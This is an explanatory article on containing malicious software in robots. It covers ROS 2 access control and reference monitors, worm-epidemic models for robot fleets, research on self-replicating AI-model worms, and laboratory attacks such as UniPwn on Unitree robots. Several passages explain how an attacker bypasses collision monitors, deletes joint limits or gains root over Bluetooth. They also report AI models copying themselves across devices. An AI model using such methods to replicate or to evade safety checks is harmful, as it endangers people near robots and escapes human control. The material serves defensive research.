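# Containing harmful software in robots: sandboxes, access controls and update restrictions

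## What has to be contained in a robot

A robot is one or more general-purpose computers connected to sensors and actuators, such as motors, valves and grippers, which turn commands into physical force. Its software can change after it leaves the factory, through updates, downloads or break-ins, and whoever changes the software can change how the robot moves. Containment means limiting what harmful software can reach or do once it is running, rather than keeping it out. It also applies to whole fleets, because harmful code may copy itself between robots that share a flaw, as worms do among office computers.

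### A command on its way to the wheels

The example in this section is a wheeled delivery robot whose maker bought the navigation program from another company. Some real products come close to this. Coco Robotics' Coco 2, which can travel on streets and bike lanes at up to 13 mph, relies partly on mapping and visual positioning from Niantic Spatial, according to TechRepublic's *Delivery Robots Hit Streets Backed by Niantic’s Pokémon GO-Era Mapping* (2026). Robot.com, another delivery company, told The Robot Report that its platform combines classical robotics with third-party "brain" software. The example robot runs ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System (open-source software through which a robot's programs exchange messages), and Nav2, an open-source navigation package for it. Commercial systems may differ in detail, but ROS 2 and Nav2 are publicly documented, so a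 reader can trace a command through each layer of the software.

The command starts in the navigation program, an ordinary process on the robot's main computer. The program reads the map and the laser scanner, works out a path, and many times a second produces a forward speed and a turning rate. A sandbox could already contain the program at this stage. A sandbox is an enforced boundary that restricts the files, devices, network links and commands a program can use. A good one could let the navigation program read the laser scanner but block its access to the internet, the stored camera footage and the port that leads to the motors.

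From there the command enters the message layer. ROS 2 programs publish messages on named channels called topics, and other programs subscribe to them. In Nav2 the velocity passes through a smoother, which evens out changes in speed, and then through a program called Collision Monitor, which compares it with the sensor readings and slows or stops the robot if something is too close. The result goes out on a topic called cmd_vel, which controls the wheels. Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor* tells installers that the monitor must come last in this chain, which they arrange by editing topic names in a start-up script.

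That is only a convention for how the programs are connected, and nothing enforces it. If another program can publish on cmd_vel directly, its commands bypass the check. Access control prevents this by enforcing rules about which user or program may read which data or issue which command. Here the rule would be that only Collision Monitor may publish on cmd_vel.

The next layer is the motion controller. ros2_control's *Getting Started*, the introduction to the ROS 2 framework for this layer, describes a controller manager that repeatedly reads the state of the hardware, updates every active controller and writes the results back. A controller might turn "half a metre per second, bearing left" into a separate speed for each wheel. Users load, activate and unload controllers by sending the manager requests over ROS. Access control therefore has to cover these requests too, because a program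 with permission to swap the controller can bypass cmd_vel.

Finally, a small piece of driver software sends each wheel's target to the motor driver, the circuit that feeds current to the motor. Engineers can put an independent limit on motion at this level, below the general-purpose software. The limit usually sits in a safety controller, a separate, simpler computer or circuit that can slow or stop the machine whatever the main software commands. Keeping the limit independent takes some care. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019), a draft document of the ROS 2 project, notes that a robot's joint limits are usually stored in a description file on its own disk. An attacker who compromises the file system can delete them and then drive the joints until the robot breaks.

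Update restrictions, the remaining type of barrier, apply earlier, when software such as the navigation program is installed or updated. They determine who may install software, what proof of origin the robot checks, and whether an old version may be reinstalled.

The same logic applies to robots with more complex bodies, which have more layers. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) reviewed 89 studies relevant to the security of humanoid robots in *SoK* and sorted attacks and defences into seven layers: the physical body, sensing, data processing, the message layer, decision-making, applications and the social interface with people. Security problems clustered where one layer meets the next. They advise treating every such interface as an enforcement point that checks who may communicate, what they may send and whether it is within safe limits, and that keeps a record.

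### Attackers, suppliers and AI models

A harmful velocity on that path can come from an outside attacker who got in through, for example, the wireless link, the phone app or the technicians' remote administration tool. It can also come from the supplied program, if the supplier is malicious or made a mistake, or from an AI model that chooses badly even though nobody has tampered with it.

Each of these origins has a basis in current products. Attackers gain when robots share parts. Semafor's *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets* notes that Coco 2 and the robots of its competitor Cartken both run on Nvidia's Jetson computing platform. A flaw in that platform could in principle expose both fleets. As for AI models, *Context is king* (Nefedov, 2026) describes how Avride uses vision-language models (AI systems that interpret images and text together) in the cloud as a safety net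 for its delivery robots, which handle ordinary driving on board.

Robots now have app stores, and a program downloaded from one can change what a robot can physically do. Vávra (2026), in *Blíží se budoucnost z Terminátora?*, reports that the company OpenMind opened a store for humanoid and four-legged robots with five apps, support for machines from ten makers and more than a thousand developers at work. *逐际动力最新发布技能商城，5分钟就能教会机器人新动作* (智东西, 2026) describes how the robot maker LimX Dynamics demonstrated its own store on 30 November 2026. The founder told a robot to hand him the water on the table, and it could not. After he uploaded a grasping skill through the store, the robot picked up the water and gave it to him.

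Moulard and colleagues give an example of how a malicious third-party program could cause harm without controlling a robot's motors directly. A robot follows a person using a third-party object tracker, and its speed rises with the distance to that person. If the tracker falsely reports that the person is very far away, the robot suddenly accelerates and hurts its user. The tracker can also make the robot go left by reporting the person further to the left, which in effect lets the tracker's developer drive the robot remotely.

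An accidental bug in a tracker's distance estimate would produce the same lurch, and so would an AI model's error in interpreting the scene. This is the case for containment at the point of action. The motor driver receives only a number, which can't be used to tell whether malice, carelessness or a bad inference produced it. A cap on speed near people works in all three cases, without anyone having to diagnose the cause first.

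Motion limits work only against harm that shows in the robot's motion. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from the SparkLab group at Xspark AI and several universities, says that safeguards elsewhere in the system may contain a model's error, but that dependable control cannot determine whether the robot's goal is appropriate or authorised. For example, a delivery robot could drive to a thief's address without breaking any motion limit.

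An attacker also looks for a way around the barrier, whereas a buggy program interferes with it only by accident. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the United States Air Force, complained that the designers of commercial computers had assumed a benign environment, so their controls contained accidents and errors but failed against anyone who meant harm. A robot's motion limit that was tested only against faults may also fail against an attacker.

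### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Most software barriers rest partly on the principle of least privilege, which dates from the years when several people shared one large computer. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among eight design principles: every program and every user should have only the permissions that the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a permission. For a third-party component on a robot, Moulard and colleagues apply this principle through quotas on processor time and memory, and minimal input, output and access to the file system.

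Least privilege cannot take away permissions that a program needs for its task, though, and a navigation program needs permission to command motion. Access control can keep the program from replacing the motor controller or uploading video, but it cannot by itself keep the program from driving the robot into a wall, so motion limits form a separate family of controls.

The other idea, the reference monitor, is a way to enforce the permissions. Anderson's panel was considering a computer that held secrets and served users with different security clearances, some of whom might be hostile. Keeping outsiders out doesn't protect such a system from a hostile user with a legitimate account. The panel proposed that a checker examine every reference a program makes to "any program, data or device" and compare it with a list of what that user or program may do. The list can be thought of as a table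 with a row for each program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson's devices were the peripherals of a 1970s computer, but a wheel motor also fits the definition, and a purchased navigation program is in much the same position as the hostile account holder.

The checker must be tamper-proof, it must check every reference, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson showed how an existing system, the HIS 635 computer, could fail these conditions. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, for example during input and output. The operating system could not serve as the checker instead, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

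Nav2's Collision Monitor is a useful comparison, although nobody offers it as a reference monitor. It has a narrow job and, according to Nav2's *Collision Monitor*, takes sensor data directly, bypassing the planning software, so a good deal less can go wrong. But commands reach it only if the topics that carry them are named correctly, and its stop zones are lines in a parameter file. Someone with root access, or full administrative control of the computer, could redraw the zones or switch the monitor off. It may therefore guard well against collisions but fail against an attacker, unless other barriers protect the topic, the file and the operating system.

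Anderson also noted that the concept does not cover identifying users reliably, protecting the equipment physically, or keeping the hardware in working order. These omissions matter more for a robot waiting alone on a pavement than they did for a computer in a locked room. Moulard and colleagues score each threat from 1 to 3 on five scales, such as damage and ease of exploitation. They give the maximum score of 15 to the threat of an attacker with physical access altering the robot's files.

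### What physical effects change

Both older texts are about information. Saltzer and Schroeder divide security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it and denial of its use. A robot's moving mass creates problems that this scheme does not cover.

The most obvious difference between a robot and an office computer is that a robot can physically injure someone, and no backup can undo an injury. Saltzer and Schroeder mention that a reliable record of a breach can sometimes substitute for prevention. For example, an army that knows the enemy has read its battle plan can draw up another. A record can't remedy irreversible physical harm in this way. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, calculates that a 50 kg four-legged robot moving at 3 m/s carries about 225 joules, enough to cause severe injury in an uncontrolled collision.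 Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the same mass at Coco 2's top speed of 13 mph (5.8 m/s) would carry about 840 joules. Containment on a robot therefore has to act before harm occurs, and detection afterwards is much less useful than on an office network.

Acting before the event can mean acting within milliseconds. In an example from Nav2's documentation, a planner issues 20 commands a second and a smoother turns them into 100, which leaves 10 milliseconds for each. Legged robots can have even less time. Sabouri puts their balancing loops at 100 to 1,000 cycles a second, and writes that a delay of 50 milliseconds can make a robot on a staircase miss the moment when a swinging foot must take its weight. Only 15 or so of the survey's 130 sources report direct tests on four-legged robots, so such figures are better treated as orders of magnitude than as specifications. Wheeled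 robots can tolerate delays of up to half a second before stability suffers, according to the survey, but one moving at 13 mph would travel nearly three metres in that time and might hit something.

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every access checked, and they were wary of designs that save time by remembering an earlier answer, because the permission may have changed since. A robot's designer has a stronger motive to take that shortcut because the robot has to meet deadlines. Deadlines also allow harmful software to disrupt a robot without access to its motors, since a program that uses up the processor can delay other programs' commands. Moulard and colleagues recommend quotas for this reason.

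A robot's location also affects whether a command is safe. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports that the delivery company Serve Robotics changed its software after crashes at bus shelters so that its robots slow down near them. A speed that is fine on an open pavement was wrong beside a shelter, and no table of permissions would have prevented the problem, because the navigation program was allowed to request that speed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the general point that the same command can have different physical consequences depending on the state of the robot and its surroundings, so nobody can judge its safety from the command alone.

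Judging a command by its likely effect conflicts with Anderson's demand for a small checker, because the checker needs data on where the robot is and what is near it. Collecting that data takes sensors and software to interpret them, which make the checker larger, harder to verify and open to false sensor data. A fixed speed cap avoids these problems, but a cap low enough to be safe near the bus shelter makes delivery very slow everywhere else.

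The last difference is in what should happen when a check fails. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that a system deny access unless a rule permits it, partly because mistakes in such a system tend to end in refusal, which they call a safe situation. That is right for a file, but whether it is right for a motor depends on the robot's body. Sabouri's comparison of platforms rates recovery from a failure as trivial for wheeled robots, which can stop in place; complex for four-legged robots, which need active balancing and several steps to recover; and impossible for drones, which are likely to crash. A legged robot that loses power falls, possibly onto someone. Stopping isn't always safe for wheeled robots either, since a delivery robot that halts in a bike lane becomes an obstacle.

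The form of a command also affects what a robot does when it loses communication. Moulard and colleagues advise that a robot's programs should tolerate such a loss, and they contrast an instruction to go to a certain point with an instruction to hold a certain velocity. If the link fails, a robot told to go to a point stops when it arrives, but one told to hold a velocity keeps moving unless a timeout stops it.

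For machines that cannot simply stop, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends moving to the state of least risk, which depends on the task. A walking robot might lower itself to the ground, and a drone might land. Either manoeuvre needs sensors, power and a working controller until it is complete. A relay that cuts the current is therefore not enough for these robots. Some trusted control software has to keep running after the rest has gone wrong, and it has to be isolated from whatever caused the problem.

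## Models of worm outbreaks applied to robot fleets

Isolating the trusted control software inside one robot does not protect the rest of the fleet, which may have the same flaw. If harmful software can copy itself from robot to robot, the damage depends on whether it spreads faster than people or automatic defences can disconnect infected machines. Most evidence on this comes from Internet worms.

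The Morris worm of 1988, named after its author, was the first well-known program to spread itself across a network by exploiting flaws in other machines' software. It infected several thousand computers and grew fast enough to disrupt communication across the whole Internet, according to *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 simulation study by Moore, Shannon and colleagues. The second version of Code Red, which began to spread on 19 July 2001 through a flaw in Microsoft's web server, infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours, at a peak rate of 2,000 a minute. In January 2003, Slammer reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes.

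People do not repair machines by hand that quickly. During the Code Red outbreak, it took sixteen days to fix the flaw on most of the affected machines, and thousands still had it six weeks later.

### The epidemic equation and the reproduction number

Moore and colleagues describe a worm with the simplest model in epidemiology. N is the number of vulnerable machines and I is the number infected so far. The contact rate, β, is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per unit of time if all the others were still healthy. The infection then grows as

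dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

The term in brackets is the share of machines still uninfected. Early in an outbreak it is close to 1, so the number of infections grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69/β. Later, more attempts hit machines that already have the worm, and growth slows. Suppose each infected robot in a fleet of 1,000 reaches another robot every 10 minutes on average. The number of infected robots then doubles about every 7 minutes at first, and half the fleet has the worm after about 70 minutes.

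The equation contains no defence. The simplest one to add is isolation, which cuts each infected robot off from the others after a time T. By then it has infected βT others on average, a number called the reproduction number, R. The outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1, because each generation of infections is then smaller than the last.

In the example, isolation after 5 minutes gives R = 0.5. Each infected robot then infects half a robot on average, so the outbreak ends with an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 infected robots. Isolation after 30 minutes gives R = 3. If a share v of the fleet is immune, for instance because owners have already repaired the flaw, only contacts with the remaining robots lead to infection. R then falls to 3(1 − v), which is below 1 when more than two thirds of the fleet is immune.

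| Time until isolation | R | Total infected if no robot is immune | Immune share needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.5 | about 2 robots | none |
| 15 minutes | 1.5 | about 58% of the fleet | over one third |
| 30 minutes | 3 | about 94% of the fleet | over two thirds |
| 60 minutes | 6 | over 99% of the fleet | over five sixths |

The percentages in the third column come from the standard formula for the final size of an epidemic, z = 1 − e^(−Rz), where z is the share of the fleet that catches the worm. They apply to outbreaks that take hold. With R = 3, about 6 per cent of outbreaks that start from one robot die out by chance, if contacts occur at random moments. With R = 0.5, outbreaks average two infected robots, but about one in twelve reaches five or more.

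These numbers depend on the assumptions that every robot is equally likely to meet every other, β stays constant, isolation is complete and always takes the same time, and the fleet is large enough for outbreaks to stay close to the average. The last assumption fails even on the Internet. When Moore and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a worm like Code Red, it had infected 55 per cent of vulnerable machines on average after four hours, but the 95th percentile was 80 per cent. The difference came from a few lucky hits early on. They argued that a defence designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly, so they judged every defence against the 95th percentile. An operator with twenty robots has more reason to do the same, because chance causes more variation in a small fleet.

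Newer models relax some of the other assumptions. *Internet malware propagation* (Ghosh and Kumar, 2026) adds devices that have the malware but don't yet spread it, devices that their owners have cleaned, and devices protected in advance. It also allows a cleaned device to become vulnerable again after somebody reinstalls its software, as could happen to a robot when a factory reset restores its old firmware. The model's threshold is also 1, but its other values aren't directly comparable with the R used here. Its formula takes a square root because it counts a device's change from dormant to infectious as a separate generation, so a value of 3 corresponds to nine further infected devices.

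### Containment methods and their robot equivalents

Address blocking is the closest Internet equivalent of isolating a robot. Each participating machine refuses traffic from any address on a shared list of infected machines. Moore and colleagues simulated this for 360,000 vulnerable machines, with each infected one probing ten random addresses a second, as in the Code Red worm outbreak. They called a defence completely effective if it kept infections to 1 per cent after 24 hours. Address blocking met this standard only when every machine learned of each new infection within 20 minutes.

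That figure follows from the epidemic equation. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so an infected machine that probes ten random addresses a second hits one of the 360,000 vulnerable machines about once every 20 minutes. With a 20-minute delay, each infected machine therefore infects about one other, which means R = 1.

Content filtering, which drops any traffic containing a known signature of the worm, left defenders far more time to respond than address blocking did, up to two hours. Address blocking needs a new list entry for each infected machine, which keeps spreading the worm until that entry arrives. With filtering, one signature stops every copy at once, so defenders only need to have it ready while the outbreak is still small. Against a worm ten times as fast as Code Red, defenders had to respond within 3 minutes with blocking or 18 minutes with filtering to hold infections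 to 10 per cent. Filtering loses its advantage if the worm rewrites itself for each victim, because every copy then needs its own signature.

In a robot fleet, address blocking would mean revoking an infected robot's credentials so that the cloud service and the other robots reject its messages. A content filter could run on the gateway between the robots and the cloud. Neither is much use when two robots communicate directly by radio, because there is no router between them to block the messages. Each robot would need its own copy of the list of revoked credentials or the worm's signature, and a working connection to receive it.

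In the simulations, worms spread widely through gaps in filter coverage. With filters in three quarters of customer networks, a worm like Code Red still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines within a day. Filters at the 100 largest Internet providers covered 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks, but a worm ten times faster than Code Red still reached 18 per cent of machines through the remaining 0.3 per cent, however quickly the filters reacted. A fleet operator who filters everything at the cloud gateway but leaves Bluetooth open between robots leaves a similar and probably wider gap.

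Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002) proposed limiting the rate at which a computer can connect to machines it has not contacted recently. This throttling works without anyone having to detect the worm first. An infected computer contacts as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections, mostly to the same machines, so the limit rarely interferes with normal work. In a later test, a throttle stopped the real worm Nimda in under a second.

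Moore and colleagues noted that throttling on every machine could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, but that its growth would remain exponential. That is true when throttling is the only defence. If infected robots are also isolated, a tenfold cut in β cuts R tenfold, so isolating each one in the example could take 30 minutes and R would still be 0.3.

Robots seem well suited to a throttle, since a delivery robot regularly communicates with its fleet server, its charger and perhaps an operator, and rarely needs to connect to dozens of unfamiliar devices. The limit should apply only to new contacts, so that it never delays a command on an existing link. It does not help against a worm that already spreads slowly because its host rarely meets other robots.

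Patching immunises robots and lowers R in proportion to the share repaired, but it is slow. Moore and colleagues assumed that even highly motivated specialists would need at least 24 hours to develop and distribute a fix. Ghosh and Kumar fitted their model to data on Windows malware and found that the number of infections averted falls exponentially with the delay before intervention starts. The delay may be longer for robots, because an operator can't safely restart a machine in the middle of a delivery and careful makers release updates in stages. Patching is therefore mainly useful before an outbreak, and during one the faster methods have to slow the spread until robots can be patched.

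Software diversity reduces the number of machines that one flaw exposes. Code Red's contact rate was proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so halving that number would have halved the worm's speed. If a maker divided a fleet evenly among four independent software versions and a worm worked on only one, R would fall from 3 to 0.75 and the outbreak would die out. This result is calculated from the model, not measured, and it assumes that the four versions share no flaw. That is hard to achieve when they use the same computing platform and open-source libraries. The maker would also have to test and repair four versions.

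### How far the analogy holds for robots

A worm on the Internet can reach any address in a fraction of a second, whereas one that uses short-range radio can spread only when another robot is near. Robots that move carry the worm with them, but if they stay in one place and reach only their neighbours, the infection spreads outward and the number infected grows roughly with the square of time rather than exponentially.

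When a worm spreads by short-range radio, the length of each meeting between robots matters as much as the number of meetings. Two delivery robots that pass each other at walking pace, with a radio range of 10 metres, are in contact for about seven seconds, while robots parked side by side at a depot are in contact all night. An average contact rate over the whole day hides this difference. The worm might infect almost no robots in the street and all of them at the depot, so the depot is a good place for an operator to restrict radio links between robots.

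Moore and colleagues cite a 1991 finding by Kephart and White that limited defences are enough against computer viruses as long as the infection rate stays below a critical threshold. Moore and colleagues considered this irrelevant to Internet worms, which spread many orders of magnitude faster than anyone could treat them. But a worm that can spread only when robots meet might be slow enough for a modest defence to keep R below 1.

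Shared firmware and credentials also speed up a worm's spread through a fleet. Robots of one model usually run identical firmware, so an attack that works on one is likely to work on all. Sabouri contrasts Boston Dynamics' Spot, which uses separate cryptographic keys for each robot, with robots from the Chinese maker Unitree, in which researchers have found weaknesses in credentials shared across the fleet and flaws that could let an infection pass between robots over Bluetooth. With separate keys, an attacker who extracts the key from one robot still has to break into the next.

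Cloud connections can make the epidemic model irrelevant. Sabouri also describes a remote-access service in Unitree robots, disclosed in 2025, that kept them permanently connected to the manufacturer's servers and could have served as a back door without the operator's knowledge. If an attacker takes over such a service, or an account with authority over a whole fleet, every robot can receive the harmful software at once, without it spreading from robot to robot. Epidemiologists call this a common-source outbreak, as when food from one kitchen poisons many people. Isolating infected robots one at a time does little good until someone revokes the account or cuts off the service.

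Quarantine also has to allow for robots that can't safely stop immediately. In Tom's Guide's *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior*, Giuseppe Serio of Upstream recommends first finding out which machines are affected and what they are doing, then restricting their communication with the rest of the fleet, bringing them to a safe state, and checking their software before restarting them. Serio has a commercial interest in the subject because Upstream sells security for connected vehicles, but the order makes sense.

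Isolating a robot before it stops moving can also reduce R, because the time T in the formula ends when the robot can no longer infect others. A robot that can drop its links to other robots while keeping the one to its operator could be isolated within seconds and then finish crossing the road. This requires separate channels. If the worm spreads through the link that carries the operator's commands, cutting that link may cause the accident the quarantine was meant to prevent, especially if the robot is remotely controlled and has to keep its balance.

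False alarms also do more harm in a robot fleet than on an office network. If a system halts robots automatically, an attacker can stop the whole fleet by faking the signs of an infection. Serio recommends comparing signals across many machines and judging each machine by its assigned task. Heavy use of the graphics processor, for example, is normal in a working robot but suspicious in a parked one. These checks reduce false alarms but take time, and every extra minute raises R.

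Sabouri's survey proposes a model of infection in a fleet of four-legged robots and targets for containing it. These are not test results. An operator setting a target for a particular fleet would need to measure how often the robots come within range of each other, how long an infection takes to transfer between them, and how quickly someone notices it.

### Worms driven by AI models

All of the worms so far carried a fixed set of attacks, which is why patching and diversity work against them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested whether an AI model could remove that limit. Their experimental worm uses a language model to examine each machine and choose an approach suited to it. The model is small enough to run on one graphics processor, and when the worm takes over a machine with a suitable processor, it installs another copy of the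 model there. Copies of the worm on weaker devices send their queries to these machines, so the worm doesn't depend on any commercial AI service that could cut it off.

The isolated test network contained 33 machines, a mix of Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The researchers had given every machine common, real-world weaknesses. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines per run and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chains of infection reached seven generations. The worm also read public advisories while it ran, which let it exploit three flaws published after the model's training had ended.

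However, the worm spread slowly. On the project's web page, Guan and colleagues report that it needed about five days to reach half the network, because each target took hundreds of calls to the model. In the epidemic equation, that pace means each infected machine infects another about every day and a half, compared with every 20 minutes for Code Red. If defenders isolated each machine within a day, R would be about 0.7. The same equation predicts 26 infected machines after seven days, more than the worm reached, perhaps because the remaining machines were harder to infect.

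The test network was flat, meaning that every machine could reach every other, and the researchers write that even basic division into segments would have limited the worm's spread substantially. But they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so a criminal version may be harder to detect. They also expect the worm to get faster as hardware and models improve.

Using three kinds of system with different weaknesses did not stop the worm, though it may have slowed it, since the worm had to work out an approach for each target. On a fleet of identical robots, the worm could reuse one approach, and this delay would be lost. Diversity is therefore useful for gaining time to isolate robots, but not for protecting those that run different software. Repairing known flaws and configuring systems well remain a better defence, because the worm used published but unrepaired weaknesses and poor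 configuration, and discovered no new flaws.

Robots often have less computing power than an office server with a graphics processor, so research on cheap devices is relevant to them. The AI company Anthropic published a study of such devices on 12 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, a model with 9 billion parameters set itself up on eight of nine kinds of hardware, which included boards from Nvidia's Jetson family, also used in some delivery robots. A larger model ran across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, but produced only 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, far too slow for most purposes.

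Anthropic tested replication on eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 was much too large for the devices and ran on a separate server. It installed a far smaller model on each device, and none of the other open models tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. The researchers had also left the devices without passwords, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. The trials therefore showed that a large model running elsewhere can direct the spread through unprotected devices, but did not show that a small model can spread by itself.

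The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic projects small models will be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Anthropic expects the number of copies of any resulting worm to double over days rather than minutes. Copies that inherited notes from earlier attempts succeeded more often, which suggests faster spread. The success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

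An experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, suggests that the timescale may be shorter than days. Euronews (2026) reports that after a single instruction, an AI model small enough to run on one high-end graphics processor copied itself across computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it after three stages, which took less than an hour each on average. This timing comes from a successful run, and the model produced a working copy in only a third of its attempts.

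For now, these worms are easier to spot because the models they carry take up gigabytes. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving the largest models around a monitored company network would generate a great deal of suspicious traffic. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic says that even a worm with a smaller model has to choose between spreading fast and staying hidden. Limiting how much data robots may send each other would take advantage of this.

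Short-range radio already limits how much data robots can pass to each other. Bluetooth Low Energy carries at most about 2 megabits a second, so sending a gigabyte would take more than an hour, while robots passing in the street are in range for only seconds. A small program that uses a model running elsewhere would avoid this problem, as the weaker devices did in the Toronto experiment. But it would need a network connection to that model, which an operator could block by allowing robots to contact only a short list of servers.

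A worm also needs a way into each machine, whatever is directing it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the research organisation GovAI, identifies the main bottleneck for highly destructive worms as finding flaws that need no user action, give extensive control, and affect widely used software. On the Internet, only flaws in a few popular products meet the last condition, but in a fleet of identical robots, any flaw in the standard firmware does. GovAI based the paper's risk estimates partly on a small pilot survey and calls them highly uncertain.

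## Laboratory attacks on robots

Security researchers have attacked their own robots and found several flaws in the standard firmware of popular models that would let a worm in. Some researchers only gained administrative control of a robot's computer, some made the robot move, and in two cases researchers used one humanoid robot to take over another.

### Industrial arms, 2017 to 2020

Early attacks targeted factory arms. In *Rogue Robots*, a 2017 study by the security company Trend Micro and the Politecnico di Milano, Maggi, Quarta and colleagues attacked a standard industrial arm in a cage in their laboratory. The arm's controller is the computer that turns an operator's instructions into currents for the motors. The team assumed an attacker who could reach the controller over the network or through its external ports, but who did not break open the case. They report that such an attacker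 could combine several flaws in the controller to put small defects into products, damage the arm, steal trade secrets or injure someone. They inferred the risk of injury, since nobody stood in the cage.

The controllers lacked basic protections. They ran old operating systems and libraries with known flaws, and some had default passwords that owners could not change. Makers were also gradually moving safety functions from fixed wiring into software, where attackers can reach them more easily.

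To see whether outsiders could get that far, the team searched three services that index devices on the Internet. They found 28 exposed robots from five makers. They also found 83,673 industrial routers, the kind makers use to maintain their robots remotely, and 5,105 of these required no login. For ethical reasons, the team did not try to connect to the robots, and the count doesn't show how many of the routers were connected to a robot. Some makers maintained their robots over a private mobile network. If a maker configured this network badly, every factory with its robots could reach the others, and a worm could spread between companies that have no other connection.

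According to Fortune (2017), researchers at the security firm IOActive remotely broke into the software of Universal Robots arms, which work beside people without a cage, and disabled key safety features. The safety of people near the arms therefore depended at least partly on software that an attacker could change. In 2018 the firm infected SoftBank's small humanoids NAO and Pepper with experimental ransomware. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports that the ransomware also disabled the factory reset, which an owner would otherwise have used to remove it.

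Trend Micro and the Politecnico di Milano returned to factory arms in 2020 with *Rogue Automation*, a study of the task programs that tell an arm what to do. Each maker has its own language for these programs, which can often read files and open network connections as well as move the arm. The languages gave owners no fine-grained way to allow some of these actions and forbid others. The team used one of the languages to write an experimental worm that could look for other robots on the network and copy itself to them. Task programs did not run in a sandbox, so nothing stopped a welding program, for example, from sending files to another robot, which it has no need to do.

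### UniPwn and the audit of the G1

Much of the recent work concerns robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The owner of a new Unitree robot connects it to Wi-Fi with a phone, which sends the network's name and password to the robot over Bluetooth. UniPwn, an attack that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published on 20 September 2025, gave an attacker full control of the robot through this Bluetooth connection. It worked on the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1.

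IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains how two weaknesses combined. All the robots encrypted their Bluetooth links with the same keys, which Makris had already published in July, and accepted anyone who had those keys as an authorised user. The robots then passed the network name and password to a script that ran with root access, without checking them for hidden commands. An attacker therefore only needed to be within Bluetooth range.

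Two ordinary precautions, a separate key for each robot and a proper check on the text, would each have made the attack much harder. With the check in place, a stranger who got in could have changed the Wi-Fi settings but not run commands as root. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice from a hackers' group in Austin, notes that the severity score for the script flaw assumes a logged-in user. That assumption is misleading because the shared keys let anyone log in.

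One flaw affected four models because they share software. NIST (2025), the American standards agency that runs the national vulnerability database, records that all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same code, with one main branch for humanoids and another for four-legged robots. Even robots with very different bodies therefore had little of the software diversity that lowers R in the epidemic model.

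Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only restarted the robot. They called the flaw wormable because an infected robot could scan for others nearby and take them over without human help, but neither IEEE Spectrum nor AHA! describes a test of this. Makris also warned that an attacker could install a hidden program that blocks new firmware. An update sent to stop an outbreak would then fail on the infected robots.

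The researchers had first contacted Unitree on 14 May. On 20 July the company indicated that a fix might take years, and according to the researchers it stopped answering them that month. On 29 September, nine days after publication, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. AHA! checked on 7 October and found that recent updates had not removed the flaw. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that owners need to hack the robot to make it truly secure. He advised them to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth.

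The same three people, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), examined the G1 more closely in *Cybersecurity AI*. They had a robot in their possession, so they could take apart its firmware and watch its programs run, which is far more access than a passer-by with a Bluetooth radio has. They found another shared secret, a key that protects configuration files and was identical on several G1 units. They also recorded the robot sending battery data, the temperature and torque of every joint, and a list of active services to two remote servers every five minutes, without notifying its operator.

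The audit has thinner evidence for its description of the G1 as a covert surveillance device. Sound, video and laser scans circulate unencrypted on the robot's internal network, but the audit's limited inspection could not confirm surveillance through these channels. The robot's reports of about 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes average roughly 0.12 kilobits a second, whereas the audit gives about 1,000 kilobits a second for the connection to the main server. The audit does not explain the difference, which leaves room for suspicion.

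The team then ran an AI hacking agent on the G1's own processor to see whether the robot could attack other systems. The agent mapped the connections to Unitree's servers and tried to log in anonymously, but the server refused. It also prepared logins with certificates recovered from the robot. The team did not use these for ethical reasons, so the attack on Unitree's servers was never fully carried out. The audit reports no harmful movement or spread to another robot.

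The audit nevertheless describes the G1's security as the most mature its authors have seen in a commercial robot. One of its tables lists the G1 as having no built-in secrets, which contradicts the audit's main finding. If the overall ranking is right, the other commercial robots they have seen have even weaker security.

### UniBLEed and its repair

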